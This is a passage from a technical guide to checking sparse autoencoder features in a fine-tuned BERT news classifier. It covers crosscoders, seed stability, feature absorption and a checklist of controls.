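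The texts on which the two classifiers disagree are more informative. Of the 7,600 test texts, the linear classifier of Zhang and colleagues misclassified about 580 and BERT about 400, so BERT must have correctly classified at least 180 that the linear classifier got wrong. If a feature labeled "sports topic" is active on those of them that contain sports vocabulary but aren't about sports, and inactive on sports reports without that vocabulary, the label is wrong.

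### Features that were there before fine-tuning

To claim that fine-tuning taught BERT a sports feature, one has to show that the base model lacks it. Comparing Nadipalli's separately trained SAEs can't establish this because their features don't correspond to each other. Someone who is only checking which evidence a classifier relies on may not need to know when a feature arose.

A simple alternative is to train one SAE on an equal mixture of hidden states from the base and fine-tuned models and run it on each. Suppose a feature is active on 24% of Sports texts and 2% of other texts in the fine-tuned model. If the rates in the base model are 22% and 2%, the feature was already there. If they are 5% and 4%, the base model already used the direction, but fine-tuning made it specific to Sports. If both are zero, fine-tuning may have created the feature, or the base model may represent the same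 thing along another direction. The latter is most likely in the upper layers, which fine-tuning changes most. A missing feature is also weak evidence if the SAE reconstructs either model's states poorly.

A crosscoder allows for different directions. It is an SAE that reads the hidden states of both models for the same text and computes a single activation $f_j$ for each feature, but has a separate decoder direction for each model:

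$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = b^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}} = b^{\text{tuned}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

If only the fine-tuned model uses a feature, its base direction should shrink to zero. One can therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

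The value is 1 for a feature found only in the fine-tuned model, 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both models, and 0 for one found only in the base model. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an L1 penalty can produce a value of 1 for a feature that the base model also has.

An error called complete shrinkage can make an existing concept look new in a crosscoder. The penalty increases with the length of each direction, so it can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.25 in the base model, and the activation is 1. With a squared error and a penalty weight of 0.6, the best length is the true strength minus 0.3, or zero if that is negative. The fine-tuned direction gets a length of 0.7 and the base direction gets zero. The concept then looks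 new in the crosscoder, although fine-tuning only made it four times as strong.

Latent decoupling, the other artefact, can occur because the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one feature or two. If both models have a concept at strength 1, one shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two features that are active on the same texts, one with a direction only in the base model and one with a direction only in the fine-tuned model, also add 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder may therefore learn the pair, and the feature found only in the fine-tuned model will look new. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with directions that matched exactly.

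BatchTopK limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. This removes the pressure to shrink weak directions. It also discourages splitting a shared feature into a pair, because the pair would count twice towards the limit. Minder and colleagues compared L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with about 100 active features per token. With L1, 3,176 features seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a check for the shrinking and splitting artefacts. With BatchTopK, most of the features that seemed to exist only in the chat model passed.

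The check, called latent scaling, finds what multiple of the feature's contribution in the fine-tuned model best fits the base model's hidden states. It then does the same for the fine-tuned model's hidden states and divides the first multiple by the second. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.25, which recovers the true relative strength even though the crosscoder's base direction is zero. Applying the same calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error shows which artefact is responsible, because shrinkage leaves the missing concept in the error and decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

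They also tested how much the new features affect the chat model's output. They added the features' contributions to the base model's hidden states, ran the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the distance between the result and the chat model's normal output. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ reduced this distance by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With L1, a high $\Delta$ didn't predict a larger effect. One could test a classifier the same way by adding the apparently new features' contributions to the base model's layer-9 states, running the fine-tuned layers 10 to 12 and the head, and counting how many of the fine-tuned classifier's predictions this restores.

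A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that fine-tuning made active on different texts, because each feature has only one activation for both models. For example, fine-tuning might make a base-model feature for all medals, including military ones, active only on sports medals. The shared SAE gives each model its own activation and can show such a change, so it is worth using both methods.

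### Features that do not recur

An SAE starts training from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

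They compared two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features on the small generative model Pythia 160M, with 32,768 features per SAE, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Overlap decreased with SAE width and $k$, and increased with longer training.

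A good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur. One feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. On average, though, features found with more seeds had better scores.

A feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily meaningless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that unstable features tend to lie in subspaces that do recur. The SAEs find the same region of the space but divide it differently. For example, one SAE might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another

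$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \quad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

The directions within each set are at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of the features counts as shared. If the directions in the first set stood for swimming, athletics and gymnastics, we could still say after a change of seed that the classifier has a region for Olympic sports, but not that it has the same swimming feature.

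Gerasimov and colleagues also report that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones have weak effects and mostly respond to rare surface forms. A broad sports feature with a large effect on the classifier should therefore recur, and failure to do so would be a warning sign. A rare feature for one cyclist's name might easily fail to recur even if the analysis is sound.

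The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These results are for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner in both matchings | BatchTopK: also cosine of 0.7 or more | ReLU with L1: same partner in both matchings | ReLU with L1: also cosine of 0.7 or more |
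|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens were already close to the reference on reconstruction and several other standard measures. So an SAE can reconstruct hidden states well even if most of its individual features would be different with more training data. It is also weak evidence of agreement when two features are partners in both matchings. In one such pair, with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller SAE was described as being about medical topics and the one from the reference as being about mathematical expressions and code.

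The table may even overstate how well features recur. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. This is very unlikely to happen by chance among thousands of features, so the runs probably started from the same random weights. Changing the seed as well would presumably lower the percentages.

The AG News training set has about 5.3 million tokens, close to the smallest amount in the table. Its short news items, in four classes, are much less varied than general web text, and an SAE with 6,144 features is smaller than any in the study, so the 2.2% figure can't be used to predict the result for a BERT classifier. But good reconstruction on AG News can't replace a check with other seeds.

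Training three to five SAEs with different seeds takes little compute for a model of this size. Researchers can then report, for each named feature, how many of the other SAEs contain a match and whether the matches are active on similar numbers of texts from each class. Comparing activations on held-out texts also helps, because two features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 may still be active on nearly the same texts.

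Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, quickly screen features using only one SAE by taking the dot product of each feature's encoder row and decoder column. In standard SAEs, many features score close to 1 and a substantial group scores close to 0. The score correlated at 0.65 with a feature's similarity to its nearest counterpart in another SAE, and at 0.32 with its interpretability score. The score is good enough for deciding which features to examine first, but not for showing that a particular feature recurs in other SAEs.

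Brzozowski and Chung also propose a training method that forces the product to equal 1 for every feature. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the method made SAEs more consistent across seeds and nearly eliminated dead features. However, it gives all features the same score, so the score can no longer identify the bad ones.

### Features that miss cases they should catch

The errors so far make a feature look more meaningful than it is. A label can also mislead by being too broad: it fits every text that activates the feature, but also fits texts that don't. Feature splitting is the harmless version of this. *A is for Absorption* describes an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Each feature misses the tokens the other covers, but together they cover all tokens starting with that letter.

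Absorption is more troublesome because the gaps in a feature's activation are hard to predict from its label. Suppose sport and swimming have directions at right angles, each of length 1, and swimming never occurs without sport. An SAE with a separate feature for each needs two activations of 1 on the Phelps item, giving an L1 penalty of 2. If the swimming feature's direction is instead the sum of both, scaled to length 1, a single activation of 1.41 gives the same reconstruction. The sports feature can then stay inactive on swimming texts, which lowers the penalty by 0.59. Under TopK, this frees one of the $k$ places.

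*A is for Absorption* reports the same result in a toy experiment with four concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only alongside a more common one, the common concept's feature became inactive whenever the rarer concept was present. Topic classes form the same kind of hierarchy, since every swimming report is also a sports report. We should therefore expect absorption in SAEs for topic classifiers.

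An example from Gemma 2 2B shows how feature absorption can distort an ablation. A feature for words starting with "s" had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for the initial letter, about a fifth of the main feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the probe's direction was removed from the feature, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

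In a news classifier, ablating the sports feature might change nothing on an item about the swimmer Michael Phelps, because the swimming feature represents the evidence for sport. One could then wrongly conclude that the classifier didn't use that evidence. To check for this, one can train a probe for the Sports class and collect the Sports texts on which the sports feature is inactive. For each feature that is active on these texts, one multiplies its activation by the dot product of its direction and the probe's direction. If one or two narrow features have large values, they are probably replacing the sports feature, and the ablation should include them.

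Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test, which generates new texts from a feature's examples, finds gaps in the feature's coverage whatever their cause. For Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with 1 million. The correlation between a feature's sensitivity and its interpretability score was only 0.24, so a good description is weak evidence of good coverage. The test covers only fairly common features that remain active on short snippets, so it is unsuitable for a feature that depends on a whole article.

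Wider SAEs also have less overlap between seeds, so for a classifier with four classes it is sensible to start with a narrow SAE and widen it only if important distinctions are missing. Choosing $k$ is harder, because allowing more active features raised sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' results but lowered the overlap between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's.

### Checklist

Most claims don't need every control. For example, someone explaining a set of errors on AG News can skip the comparison with the base model but should still check that the feature's label holds on new texts.

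| Claim | Control | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes what activates the feature | Texts from a second source, with the label written beforehand | The label fails to predict which texts activate the feature |
| The top texts share a pattern because of this feature | Top texts for random directions, mixed in unmarked | Readers find patterns in them just as often |
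| The description is specific enough | Inactive texts from the feature's own class | The detection score falls towards 50% |
| The feature depends on what the model learned | The same search on a model with random weights | The random model has equally good features |
| The feature follows topic and not just vocabulary | Texts on which BERT and a bag-of-words classifier disagree | The feature follows the words when they conflict with the topic |
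| Learning the classes produced the feature | Fine-tuning on shuffled labels | The feature is equally clear in that model |
| Fine-tuning added or changed the feature | One SAE run on both models, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling | The base model has the feature at similar strength and on the same texts |
| The feature isn't an accident of one SAE | SAEs with other seeds, matched by direction and activation | Few or none of them contain a match |
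| The feature covers everything its label names | New texts generated from the feature's examples | The feature is inactive on many of them |
| The classifier doesn't use the concept on a given text | A probe for the concept, applied to the other active features | A narrower feature supplies the same evidence |
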